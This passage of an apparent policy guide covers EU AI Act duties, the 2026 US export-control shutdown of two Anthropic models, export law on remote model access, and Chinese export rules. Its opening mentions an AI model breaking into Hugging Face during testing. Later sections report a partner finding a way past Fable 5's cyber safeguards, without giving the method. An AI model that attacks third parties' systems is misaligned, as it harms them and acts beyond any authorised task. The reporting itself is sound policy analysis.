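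*After an AI broke into Hugging Face*, by the European DIGITAL SME Alliance, an association of small technology companies, points out that the other model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on sale in Europe and that its provider had a duty to report serious incidents. For GPT-5.6 Sol, this is the stronger argument, because an exclusion for work done before release does not obviously cover a test of a released product. The unreleased model might not be exempt either. If OpenAI had developed it from the same pre-training run as a model already on the European market, the two would count as one model under the Commission's definition.

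The break-in may also not count as a "serious incident". The Commission's 2025 guidelines include serious cybersecurity breaches "related to the model or its physical infrastructure", and mention cyberattacks. That wording fits an attack on the provider more naturally than an attack by its model on somebody else. The guidelines also include malfunctions that lead, even indirectly, to harms such as serious damage to property, so the answer could depend on how much damage Hugging Face suffered.

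Küsters wants the Commission to clarify how providers should report serious incidents that happen in tests before release. He compares AI with aviation, where independent investigators examine accidents involving test flights as well as certified aircraft. His proposal has the advantage of covering the period when a provider tests a model's most dangerous abilities, sometimes with reduced safeguards. Under the current rules, officials may have to rely on the provider to volunteer what happened.

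### What Larkspur has to do

Larkspur supplies its dense model to German customers through an API, so the model is on the EU market and Larkspur needs a representative in the EU. Training the model took 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so the systemic-risk rules also apply. Larkspur therefore had to notify the Commission within two weeks of settling its training plan, perhaps months before the first German customer sent a request.

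Larkspur's second model, the mixture of experts, is below the threshold, so Larkspur did not have to give notice of it. But it has to keep a running total of the model's training compute. If Larkspur decided to continue training past the threshold, the two weeks for giving notice would start from that decision.

Under the Commission's guidelines, a German customer that further trains its own copy of the dense model becomes the provider of the modified model if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. That limit is 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP in this case, which few customers could afford. If Larkspur keeps its training compute secret and the customer has no way to estimate it, the limit falls to a third of the systemic-risk threshold, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is a twelfth as much.

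Larkspur's position would be less certain if it had stayed out of Europe and banned European use in its terms. Suppose a Brazilian advertising agency used Larkspur's video generator to put a footballer's face on an actor, for a campaign in Portugal. The agency would have to label the video because it planned to show it in the EU. Larkspur could argue that its terms made the use unauthorised. That defence would be fairly good if the agency had hidden its plans, but poor if Larkspur's sales staff had seen the script for the Portuguese campaign. Either way, the campaign would not give Larkspur the duties of a model provider, as long as nobody had placed the model itself, or a product containing it, on the EU market.

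## What happened when the United States barred foreigners from two Anthropic models?

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreigner, inside or outside the United States, could use its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both off for everyone that night, and Fable 5 stayed off until 1 July. According to *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026), this was the first time the US government had used export controls to halt access to a commercial AI model already in wide public use. Unlike the EU's AI Act, the order applied regardless of where Anthropic offered its models.

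### The executive order of 2 June

Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026). He gave officials 60 days, until 1 August, to develop a classified process for testing the cyber abilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency would use the process to decide which models count as "covered frontier models".

Officials also had to design a voluntary framework that lets developers ask whether a model they are still building qualifies. The framework also lets them give the government access for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" receive the model, and work with officials to choose those partners.

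Under section 3(c), that part of the order cannot be read as authorising a mandatory licence or permit to release a model. But the order leaves intact agencies' powers under other laws. The administration could therefore offer voluntary review on 2 June and demand an export licence on 12 June without formally breaking its own order, although lawyers dispute whether export law permits such a demand.

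### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. The two share one underlying model (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a few partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity programme, could use it.

A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had told the government about the release several times in advance and that officials had not objected. US officials and the UK's AI Security Institute had also helped test Fable 5's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

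On the evening of 11 June, Amazon told officials that its researchers had found a way past some of those safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and also sells access to its models. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Anthropic's statement and Axios' reporting give the following times for 12 June, all in US Eastern time:

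- Early in the day, officials spent hours urging Anthropic to withdraw the new model.
- At 1 pm, according to an Anthropic source, they gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down.
- At 5:21 pm, Anthropic received the order.
- By about 10 pm, users had lost access to Fable 5.

The order was a letter from Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary. He required Anthropic to get a licence before transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to a Bloomberg report carried in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). He threatened civil and criminal penalties, and cited laws on technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence, but did not explain why these two models needed controls. Export lawyers call this an "is-informed" letter, which the Commerce Department can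 use to impose a licence requirement on one company immediately, without writing a general rule.

Permanent residents do not count as foreign persons, so a German engineer in San Francisco with a green card could have kept using Fable 5, while a colleague on a temporary work visa could not have. Anthropic could not reliably tell such customers apart in real time, because a billing address or internet connection shows roughly where a user is, but not their citizenship or immigration status. The company therefore cut off everyone, including Americans, and left its other models running.

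### Did Anthropic refuse to act?

David Sacks, a White House adviser, gave the government's version on X that weekend. He wrote that a trusted partner of both sides had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Sacks said that Amodei refused and that the government then reluctantly imposed the controls. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* quotes another official, who told Politico that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us".

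Officials also complained about the company's attitude. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, several sources say the government had told Anthropic that this release would be the first test of the new executive order. Another reported motive was suspicion that a group linked to China had already gained access, though according to Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, it was unclear which group or how the White House knew. Anthropic said officials had never raised the matter with it.

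Anthropic says it received a demand without details. In its 12 June statement, the company described the evidence as verbal and the flaw as narrow, and a source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company had never refused to fix anything. Anthropic later tested other models on the findings in Amazon's report. Several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, identified the same software vulnerabilities. In one case, Fable 5 had also produced code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Every model Anthropic tried could do the same, including its own small and much older Haiku 4.5.

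The two accounts agree more than their wording suggests. In both, officials asked for the models' withdrawal on 12 June, and Anthropic left them up until the letter came. Officials saw this as a refusal, but 90 minutes was very little time to assess an unexplained threat and recall a product that, by Anthropic's count, had reached hundreds of millions of people. Still, Anthropic produced a fix in under three weeks, so officials had some reason to think it could do more than argue.

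Officials told Fox Business that the bypass opened the full cyber abilities of Mythos 5, while Anthropic says it exposed none of the abilities that set Mythos apart. The public evidence favours Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, head of the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with its contents. Anthropic gave her the report and also made the comparison with other models. But officials have offered little in reply. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on the government's evaluation of the risks and not on a phone call, but it reports no technical findings from him.

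Some critics suspected another motive, because Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon's decision to designate it a supply-chain risk. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the Trump administration, said he could not tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about national security. Sacks denied that the order had any connection with the Pentagon dispute.

### Customers and foreign staff

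Customers had no warning. Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK had been using Fable 5 when it was shut off, and politicians in several countries cited the shutdown as a reason to build their own models. Legion LegalTech, an American customer with employees in Canada, sued the government. The measure was meant to prevent cyberattacks, but for two weeks it also stopped the partners in Project Glasswing from using Mythos 5 to defend their systems.

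Many people at Anthropic were born abroad and needed the models for their work. The order covered deemed exports, so Anthropic needed a licence before any of them who counted as foreign persons could use the models, even in California.

### Could the control have lasted?

Anthropic argued that blocking one model achieves little when others can do the same thing. It said that recalling every model with a flaw of this size would "essentially halt all new model deployments" by leading developers. On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House of Representatives asked Lutnick whether the capability was unique to any developer, whether unrestricted open-weight models also had it, and whether his department had tested all models against the same standard (Liccardo, Obernolte, Franklin and colleagues, 2026, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*).

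An administration official told Axios that other models did not threaten national security because none exceeded Mythos's level. The official said any future model at or above that level would have to go through the administration before release.

This reply is about the model's full abilities, whereas Anthropic was talking about the particular results in Amazon's report. The two sides agree about the full abilities, since Anthropic itself describes Mythos 5 as better than any other model at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. A control on Mythos 5 could therefore have delayed attackers until a competitor caught up. The same reasoning applies to Fable 5 only if the bypass gave users those abilities, and the public evidence suggests that it did not.

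The reply also works only for American companies. Lutnick could not have used such a letter to withdraw Kimi K2.7, which is a Chinese model. When the controls ended, Isaac Harris of the Frontier Security Institute, a non-profit, said it was still unclear how the administration would handle equally dangerous capabilities in Chinese models with fewer safeguards (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026, *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*).

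### How the controls ended

On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, or to its own foreign employees. Lutnick could change the list "at any time". The controls on Fable 5 stayed in place, so the version with fewer safeguards came back first. That would make sense if officials cared most about who was using the model, since they could vet a short list of organisations but not the general public. For four days, Anthropic's foreign staff could work with Mythos 5 but not with the safer Fable 5.

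Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day. By then the company had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic says it blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The classifier also stops harmless coding requests more often, and those requests then go to an older model.

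According to Thomas and colleagues, who saw the letter of 30 June, Anthropic agreed in return to look for security risks and deal with them, report malicious activity, and work with the government on protocols for these and future models. Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Anthropic also offered officials earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with staff and computing power for testing them.

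Anthropic is drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to try to reach agreement on when a bypass is serious enough to justify this kind of response. The scale has four criteria: how much the bypass lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily others could discover it. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's finding would score low on the first, because weaker models could do the same. A shared scale would have given both sides more specific criteria to debate on 12 June, but it would not bind the Commerce Department.

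### GPT-5.6 and the choice of early users

Shortly after the shutdown, an unnamed US official reportedly said the administration was unlikely to force similar restrictions on other AI companies, according to a Reuters report on GDN Online. On 26 June, the day of Lutnick's second letter, OpenAI voluntarily limited the release of its new model GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request.

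OpenAI called this a "short-term step" and expected wider availability within weeks, in a statement quoted in Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). A week later the full launch was still on hold, and the company was in daily technical talks with officials, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026). The delay had ended by the time the European DIGITAL SME Alliance published its article on the Hugging Face break-in that OpenAI disclosed in July, which described GPT-5.6 Sol as already on sale in Europe.

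Reports differ on the extent to which the White House chose the first users. OpenAI said only that it had told the government which partners were taking part. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* describes those partners as "government-approved". There is no such doubt about Mythos 5, because Lutnick's letter listed its first users.

There is a reasonable case for selecting some companies for early access. If a model can find flaws in the software that runs power grids, the companies that run the grids should have it before attackers do, and officials may know which of them are most exposed. But early access is commercially valuable, since a bank on the list can find and repair its weaknesses while a competitor waits. Thomas and colleagues report much criticism of the selection as unfair and opaque. In September a group of policy advocates was still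 urging Trump to publish the framework for reviewing models (*Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026), so a company that wanted to be a trusted partner could not look up what the government required.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses "super intelligence" to mean AI. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX's xAI. The companies made voluntary commitments on internal controls, audits and oversight by their boards, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

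On 3 December, company leaders and the chairs of the administration's AI task force agreed on the first deadlines, which cover four of the goals. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a description of the accord as "nonbinding". The companies are to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the companies also set a January date for board reviews.

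The auditors are therefore due a month before the standards. They can start by examining how each company works, but they will have no common test that a company could fail until the standards exist.

### What binds the companies, and what users abroad can expect

| Measure | Legal force | If the company does not comply |
|---|---|---|
| Review under Executive Order 14409 | Voluntary | No penalty in the order, but BIS may turn to export controls |
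| Letter of 12 June | Binding on Anthropic until 30 June | Civil and criminal penalties |
| Anthropic's commitments of 30 June | Promises made in return for the lifting of controls | Commerce may require a licence again |
| Staged release of GPT-5.6 | Government request | No announced penalty |
| White House Accord | Voluntary | No legal penalty |

The line between voluntary and binding is less clear in practice than in the table. When asked what would make the next developer come forward, Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". HSF Kramer likewise concludes that the threat of sudden export controls makes staying out of the review risky. The administration can also act quickly. Kessler said other departments do not necessarily review an is-informed letter, as they do a licence application.

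None of these measures gives a customer abroad a right to keep access to a model. If Lutnick sent Larkspur the same letter, its German customers might first hear of it when their requests failed. Larkspur would have to apply for the licence, and the customers could do little but wait or switch providers. The executive order expressly creates no rights enforceable against the US government. The accord's deadlines don't cover access, only safety teams, auditors, standards and boards.

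Customers abroad may have to wait even when no licence is required. When Anthropic announced that the controls were over, it said it was still coordinating with the government on access to Mythos 5 for more of its Glasswing partners, including those outside the United States.

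## Does US export law cover the use of a model from abroad?

US export law plainly covers sending a model's weights to another country, but it is much less clear whether it covers someone in Berlin using a model that runs in California. From 2009 onwards BIS, the Commerce Department's export office, advised companies that remote use of software was generally not an export. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick took the opposite position in June 2026 by barring foreigners from using two Anthropic models without a licence. He withdrew the requirement 18 days later, before any court had ruled on whether he could impose it.

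### When an item needs a licence

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) apply to "items", meaning goods, software and technology. They cover items in the United States, American items abroad, and foreign products that fall under the foreign direct product rule. Those are products that a foreign company makes directly from certain American technology or software, or in a plant that depends on it. BIS uses this rule to claim authority over advanced AI chips from factories in Taiwan, which rely on American tools.

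The exporter must also check whether its plan involves a regulated transfer. The regulations cover exports, re-exports, deemed exports and "in-country transfers", which are changes in who uses an item, or what it is used for, within one foreign country. If a Singaporean company sells its AI servers to another company in Singapore, BIS may require a licence even though the chips never leave the country.

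Most licence requirements come from the Commerce Control List, where each entry has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). In 3A090, the entry for advanced AI chips, the 3 stands for electronics and the A for equipment; an E in place of the A would stand for technology. Items that aren't on the list usually need no licence, but other rules restrict who may receive them and for what purpose. Many of those rules apply only if the exporter has "knowledge" of a forbidden use, which includes awareness of a high probability of it.

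An is-informed letter, like the one Anthropic received, leaves no room to dispute what the company knew, because BIS has told it directly that it needs a licence. According to Rozenshtein, BIS had previously used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China. Shipping a chip to China is obviously the export of an item. When a model stays on its provider's servers, it isn't obvious that the model is an item or that letting people abroad use it is an export. A letter can't settle those questions, because BIS can require a licence only for transactions that the law lets it regulate.

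### Weights, answers or access?

A government might want to control at least three parts of an AI service: the weights, the model's answers and access to the running model. To count as "technology" under the statute, which Mayer Brown quotes, each must be "information, in tangible or intangible form, necessary for the development, production or use" of another item. The regulations use "required" instead of "necessary". Under either wording, information is technology only in relation to another item, as a blueprint is to a centrifuge, so officials should be able to name that item.

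The weights best fit export law's definition of technology, because they are information needed to run the model, but API customers never receive them. A control on weights would apply when Larkspur copied the file to Ireland or gave it to a customer, and when a foreign engineer in California opened it. An engineer who only typed questions into the model would receive no more of the technology than an API customer does.

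Rozenshtein points out that even this narrow control might bar some of the researchers whom the provider needs to fix a dangerous model. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) write in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* that up to 70% of technical staff at the leading American laboratories were born abroad. However, many of them are probably citizens or permanent residents by now, and the rules on deemed exports don't apply to people with that status.

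A model's answers can also count as technology. If a user asks for a way into a company's network and the model writes working attack code, the answer may be information that someone needs to develop or use a controlled hacking tool. Rozenshtein thinks the definition arguably covers such answers. The definition would not cover a recipe, so this approach supports a control on particular answers. It could justify blocking every foreign user only if the provider's filters couldn't reliably stop the dangerous answers, and Anthropic and the government disagreed about whether they could. Anthropic also said that the software flaws in question were already public, and the regulations generally exclude published information.

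Access is the hardest of the three to fit into the definition, because it is a service, not information. The Commerce Department would have to treat the model itself as the technology and each use as a release of it. Mayer Brown believes this would be the first time the department had treated a model, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The regulations' definition has included the word "models" since at least 1996, long before anyone used it for a chatbot. Lutnick's letter also did not identify the items for which Anthropic's models were supposedly necessary.

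### Lutnick's two authorities

Lutnick based the letter on two provisions. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department place interim controls on "emerging or foundational" technologies that are essential to national security. The provision suits a new kind of model because officials can act before writing an entry for the control list. But it concerns technologies that officials have identified through an interagency process, so a challenger could ask whether they had identified these two models that way.

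The other provision, section 744.22(b) of the EAR, lets BIS notify a company that it needs a licence where there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia. The provision covers any item subject to the regulations, whether or not it is on the list. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave BIS some factual basis for seeing such a risk, but knows of no precedent for using these grounds to require a licence for every foreign person.

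The government could reply that an intelligence officer in Beijing can open an account in Germany, and that Anthropic had no reliable way to tell. That is a fair answer for anonymous customers, but it is less convincing for Anthropic's own foreign staff, whom the letter also covered and whose identities the company knew.

Neither provision changes what counts as an export. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026), a notice on another subject, describes the Act as authorising the bureau to regulate exports, re-exports and in-country transfers. Lutnick therefore had to treat a customer's use of Fable 5 as one of these.

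### What BIS had told cloud companies

BIS had considered remote computing in three advisory opinions, which Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) summarises:

- In 2009 it concluded that a company renting out computing power is not the exporter when a customer uses that power to create controlled technology and then downloads it.
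- In 2011 it applied the same reasoning to the cloud company's own staff. The company needs no deemed-export licence for foreign technicians who can see customers' controlled data.
- In 2014 it considered software that customers use in the cloud without downloading it, and found "no export of software".

The 2014 opinion is the closest to Larkspur's business, since a German customer uses Larkspur's model but never downloads it. The other two are more useful to the company that owns the Singapore data centre. The 2011 opinion doesn't give Larkspur's foreign engineers a right to handle Larkspur's weights, because it was about customers' data.

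All three opinions were still on BIS's website in June 2026, and Mayer Brown reports that companies throughout the industry rely on them. But Latham & Watkins warns that the opinions depend on the specific facts they addressed and were never meant as a complete set of rules. The opinions also assume that the user receives no controlled technology or source code, which is easily true of an accounting program but may not be true of a model that can write attack code on request.

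### The Remote Access Security Act

A bill before Congress would give BIS the power that Lutnick assumed in his letter it already had. The *Remote Access Security Act* (Congressional Record, 2026) defines remote access as a foreign person's access to a controlled item over a network, from a location other than the item's. The Commerce Secretary must first determine that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. The access can be deliberate, reckless or negligent.

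The sponsors were thinking mainly of chips. Chinese companies that could not buy advanced American chips were renting them in data centres abroad, and Bill Huizenga, a Republican from Michigan, told the House that "you can't buy it, so you shouldn't be able to rent it either". The bill covers any item under BIS's authority, so it could apply to models too. Its text refers to any foreign person, so it could even apply to a Canadian in San Francisco who used a model on a server in Oregon, although one supporter, Michael Baumgartner, described it as aimed at people from countries such as China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

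The House passed an earlier version of the Remote Access Security Act in September 2024, but the Senate let it lapse. The House passed a new version in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, and it went to the Senate Banking Committee along with a companion bill from Senators Dave McCormick and Ron Wyden. The advocacy group FDD Action was still campaigning for the bill in late June, in *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The bill had apparently not become law by 9 November. A BIS notice published that day described the bureau's powers under the Export Control Reform Act and did not include remote access, which the bill would add to the same section of that Act.

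Even if the bill passed, no one would need a licence under it until BIS wrote regulations specifying which items, users and purposes they covered.

### Legion LegalTech v. United States

Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management tools for lawyers, built its platform on Anthropic's models. Some of its developers are Canadians working from Canada. On 23 June 2026, Legion asked a federal court in Washington, DC, to set Lutnick's order aside, and said it would also seek an injunction while the case continued. According to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026), Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential". Anthropic is not a party to the case.

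Legion argues, among other things, that the order exceeded the department's authority under the statute. This is a natural argument to make, because the Export Control Reform Act exempts BIS's decisions from most of the usual court review of federal agency decisions. The Act covers exports, re-exports and in-country transfers. When a developer in Toronto asks Fable 5 to correct some code, the model stays where it was and only an answer crosses the border. BIS had told the industry for years that such use was not an export, and members of Congress from both parties had said that the law needed amending to cover remote access. If any use of a controlled program counts as an export, BIS could claim authority over a large part of the software industry without a decision by Congress.

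The government's best reply is that a model's answers can themselves be exports. The regulations have always covered intangible information, and a foreigner who receives controlled know-how by email has received an export. The same should hold when a model writes the email. The 2014 opinion dealt with software that gave its users no controlled technology, so it doesn't extend to a model that can produce such technology on demand. The pending bill is also weak evidence of what the existing Act means, since Congress may want to clarify a power that an agency already has. Gabe Amo, one of the bill's supporters in the House, said only that current law does not "explicitly" cover remote access.

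Legion has the better argument on ordinary use. The government's reasoning could justify requiring a licence for answers that contain controlled technology, or perhaps for a model whose filters had failed completely. It does not justify requiring one for a Canadian who used a model to draft a legal form. But courts give the executive a lot of discretion on national security, so a judge might accept a temporary ban on all foreign use while officials investigated.

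The court may never decide this question. Lutnick lifted the controls a week after Legion sued, and federal courts generally do not rule on an order that is no longer in force. Legion could argue that the court should still rule because Lutnick reserved the right to bring the controls back. No ruling appears to have been reported by early December 2026.

### The rise and repeal of the control on weights

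For 22 months, the Commerce Control List had an entry for model weights, ECCN 4E091. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) created it in January 2025 through its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, the AI Diffusion Rule. In the entry's number, the 4 stands for computers and the E for technology. The entry did not cover use of a model through an API, and BIS left open whether a model as a whole counted as technology.

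BIS abandoned the rule in May 2025 without enforcing it, but left the text in the regulations. The entry for model weights, 4E091, was therefore still available to Lutnick in June 2026, though he did not rely on it. It would have helped him little, since he wanted to stop people from using the models, not only from copying them. BIS formally removed the entry on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

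The list now has no entry specific to model weights, but unpublished weights in the United States are still subject to the EAR, so the general restrictions apply. Larkspur needs a licence to send its weights to a country under a broad US embargo or to a Chinese military-intelligence agency. It can ordinarily copy them to its own servers in Ireland and Singapore without one. BIS could immediately require a licence for those copies by sending Larkspur an is-informed letter. It could also use 0Y521, a holding category for items the rest of the list does not yet cover. Mayer Brown suggests using the category to tell all developers at once which technical features worry the government.

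If BIS brought back a control, Larkspur could probably still keep an encrypted backup in Ireland. Since 2016, the regulations have not treated sending or storing properly encrypted technology abroad as an export, provided the sender doesn't deliberately store it in a country under a US arms embargo. An export occurs once someone abroad receives the key. The exception suits a backup better than a working server, because the server has to decrypt the weights to answer questions.

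### The November 2026 rule on remote access to chips

The November rule that removed 4E091 also introduced a control on the chips that run models. It applies much more widely than a BIS rule of 15 January (Federal Register, 2026), which required some chip buyers to screen their customers against unauthorised remote access. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the November rule, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

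Under the new section 744.24, a company needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if it knows that the data centre will provide "significant" computing power to certain foreign companies. These are companies headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The rule therefore covers a Chinese company renting through a subsidiary in Singapore, but not a French company's office in Shanghai.

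Computing power is significant if it exceeds 12,000,000 in total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its top speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's 2022 H100 chip performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800 and the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. Data centres that share work and data as a single unit count together.

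A cluster of 760 H100s is small by the standards of frontier training. At 40% of their top speed, the chips would need almost 13 years to train Larkspur's dense model, which took 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. They could train its smaller mixture-of-experts model, which took 7.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, in about nine months.

The rule also covers chips that are already abroad. If a data centre starts renting more than the threshold to a Chinese company, BIS treats the change of use as a transfer that needs a licence. Data centres that were doing so before the rule came out have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue. BIS will consider applications case by case. The rule exempts commercial recommendation systems, such as those used by online shops and social networks.

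Because the rule applies to chips, BIS doesn't have to claim that renting out computing power is an export. The law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), concludes that the rule narrows but does not entirely overturn the agency's earlier position on remote use. The rule's legal basis is strongest for new shipments, where a controlled item crosses a border. Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's statements about existing data centres "contestable".

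### Larkspur's servers in Singapore

A separate part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever will use them. The Bureau of Industry and Security explains in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) that these countries present a higher than normal risk of diversion. It exempts chips for companies that are headquartered in the United States or whose ultimate parent is, as long as the exporter files reports.

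Larkspur rents its Singapore servers, so its position depends partly on who owns the data centre. An American owner can bring in new chips without this licence, but a Singaporean owner would need it. Larkspur might argue that the American exemption should apply because Larkspur is the real end user, but the Singaporean company would be receiving and running the chips. Larkspur can keep using the servers already there to answer its German customers. The licence for Brazil doesn't affect its Brazilian customers, because Larkspur sends no chips there.

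Larkspur also has to consider the other tenants. Suppose the same data centre rents 1,000 H100s to the Singaporean subsidiary of a Chinese group. That is above the threshold, and section 744.24 covers chips for use in a data centre that provides such access. On that wording, the owner would need a licence for its next delivery even if every new chip were for Larkspur. Larkspur might want its lease to require the owner to keep Chinese-owned tenants below the threshold.

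Larkspur's own API could raise a similar question. BIS refers to "direct or indirect access" to computing power, "to or for" a company of the kind it wants to restrict. A Chinese-owned customer whose requests kept more than 760 H100s busy would arguably have such access without renting a chip. Few customers are that large, but it would be useful for BIS to clarify this, and it is taking comments on the rule until 19 January 2027.

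### Can a control on weights protect what the model can do?

A competitor can acquire much of a model's ability without access to its weights by training another model on its answers, a method called distillation. It can get those answers through ordinary accounts. On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026).

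According to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique in talks in July. Developers everywhere do use the method, and it is not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with US models, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

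Suppose a competitor wanted 1 trillion tokens of text from Larkspur's dense model, enough to help train the 50-billion-parameter student described earlier. At an invented price of $10 per million tokens, the text would cost $10 million. The weights would stay on Larkspur's servers, so even a strict control on exporting them would not apply. Most of the text would not be controlled technology either, because it would be ordinary explanations, code and solved problems.

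A control on weights is still useful. A thief who copies the weights gets the whole model at once, can remove its safeguards and doesn't have to train anything. Distillation is slower and usually produces a weaker model, and the provider has a chance to notice the traffic and close the accounts. But the provider has to do this itself, by checking who its customers are and watching for suspicious patterns. If BIS's older opinions are right, the government can't require a licence for the requests as such.

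Graylin and Rosenwasser doubt that denying access can preserve an American lead. They report that Chinese open-weight models accounted for under 2% of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, in late 2024 and about 61% of use among its top models in 2026. These figures show that customers have alternatives to American models, but not that Chinese models have caught up in ability, because popularity also depends on price. Once a distilled model's weights are public, even its developer can't control them. At that stage, export controls can work only at the right chokepoints, as Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*.

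Chips are the obvious point of control, because the student model still has to be trained somewhere. The November rule makes training harder for a Chinese company that rents chips abroad, but its threshold still allows smaller models to be trained. Training Larkspur's student took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A company using about 750 H100s in Singapore, just under the limit, could do the same in roughly four months without triggering section 744.24.

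## What may Chinese developers send abroad, and who may serve users in China?

Chinese developers may let people abroad use their models over the internet. But since October 2026, they have had to register with the Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) before transferring certain AI technology to another country. The ministry has also proposed banning some of these transfers and requiring licences for others. Separate rules, in force since 2023, cover chatbots and similar services for the public in mainland China, including services run from abroad.

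### A draft list and a duty already in force

China has two export control systems that overlap only in part, as Liu Xiayi, Jiang Ruixin, Shi Yue and colleagues at the law firm Han Kun explain in *AI 企业出海（三）* (刘夏艺, 蒋睿馨 and 时悦, 2026). One, under the Export Control Law, covers specified goods, technology and services with both civilian and military uses. The other, under the Foreign Trade Law, uses a catalogue of technologies. Companies may not export technologies in the catalogue's prohibited category and need a licence to export those in its restricted category.

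MOFCOM and the science ministry have revised the catalogue several times since 2001. In July 2025 they added technologies for making lithium-ion batteries. *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025), a translation by the Washington research centre CSET, treats the addition as a sign that China is confident it leads the world in these technologies.

The two ministries issued the AI proposals on 16 October 2026 in MOFCOM's Announcement No. 48. They want to add 40 technologies (23 in AI, 12 in solar power and 5 in biomedicine), banning exports of 14 and restricting exports of the other 26. A ministry spokesperson called the revision routine and denied that it was aimed at any country, while AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) links it to competition with Washington. The comment period ended on 15 November, but the ministries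 do not appear to have published a final list by early December.

The other half of the announcement took effect at once. Until the revised catalogue is in force, an exporter must register on a ministry website before exporting any technology on the draft list. MOFCOM's announcement requires this in four situations:

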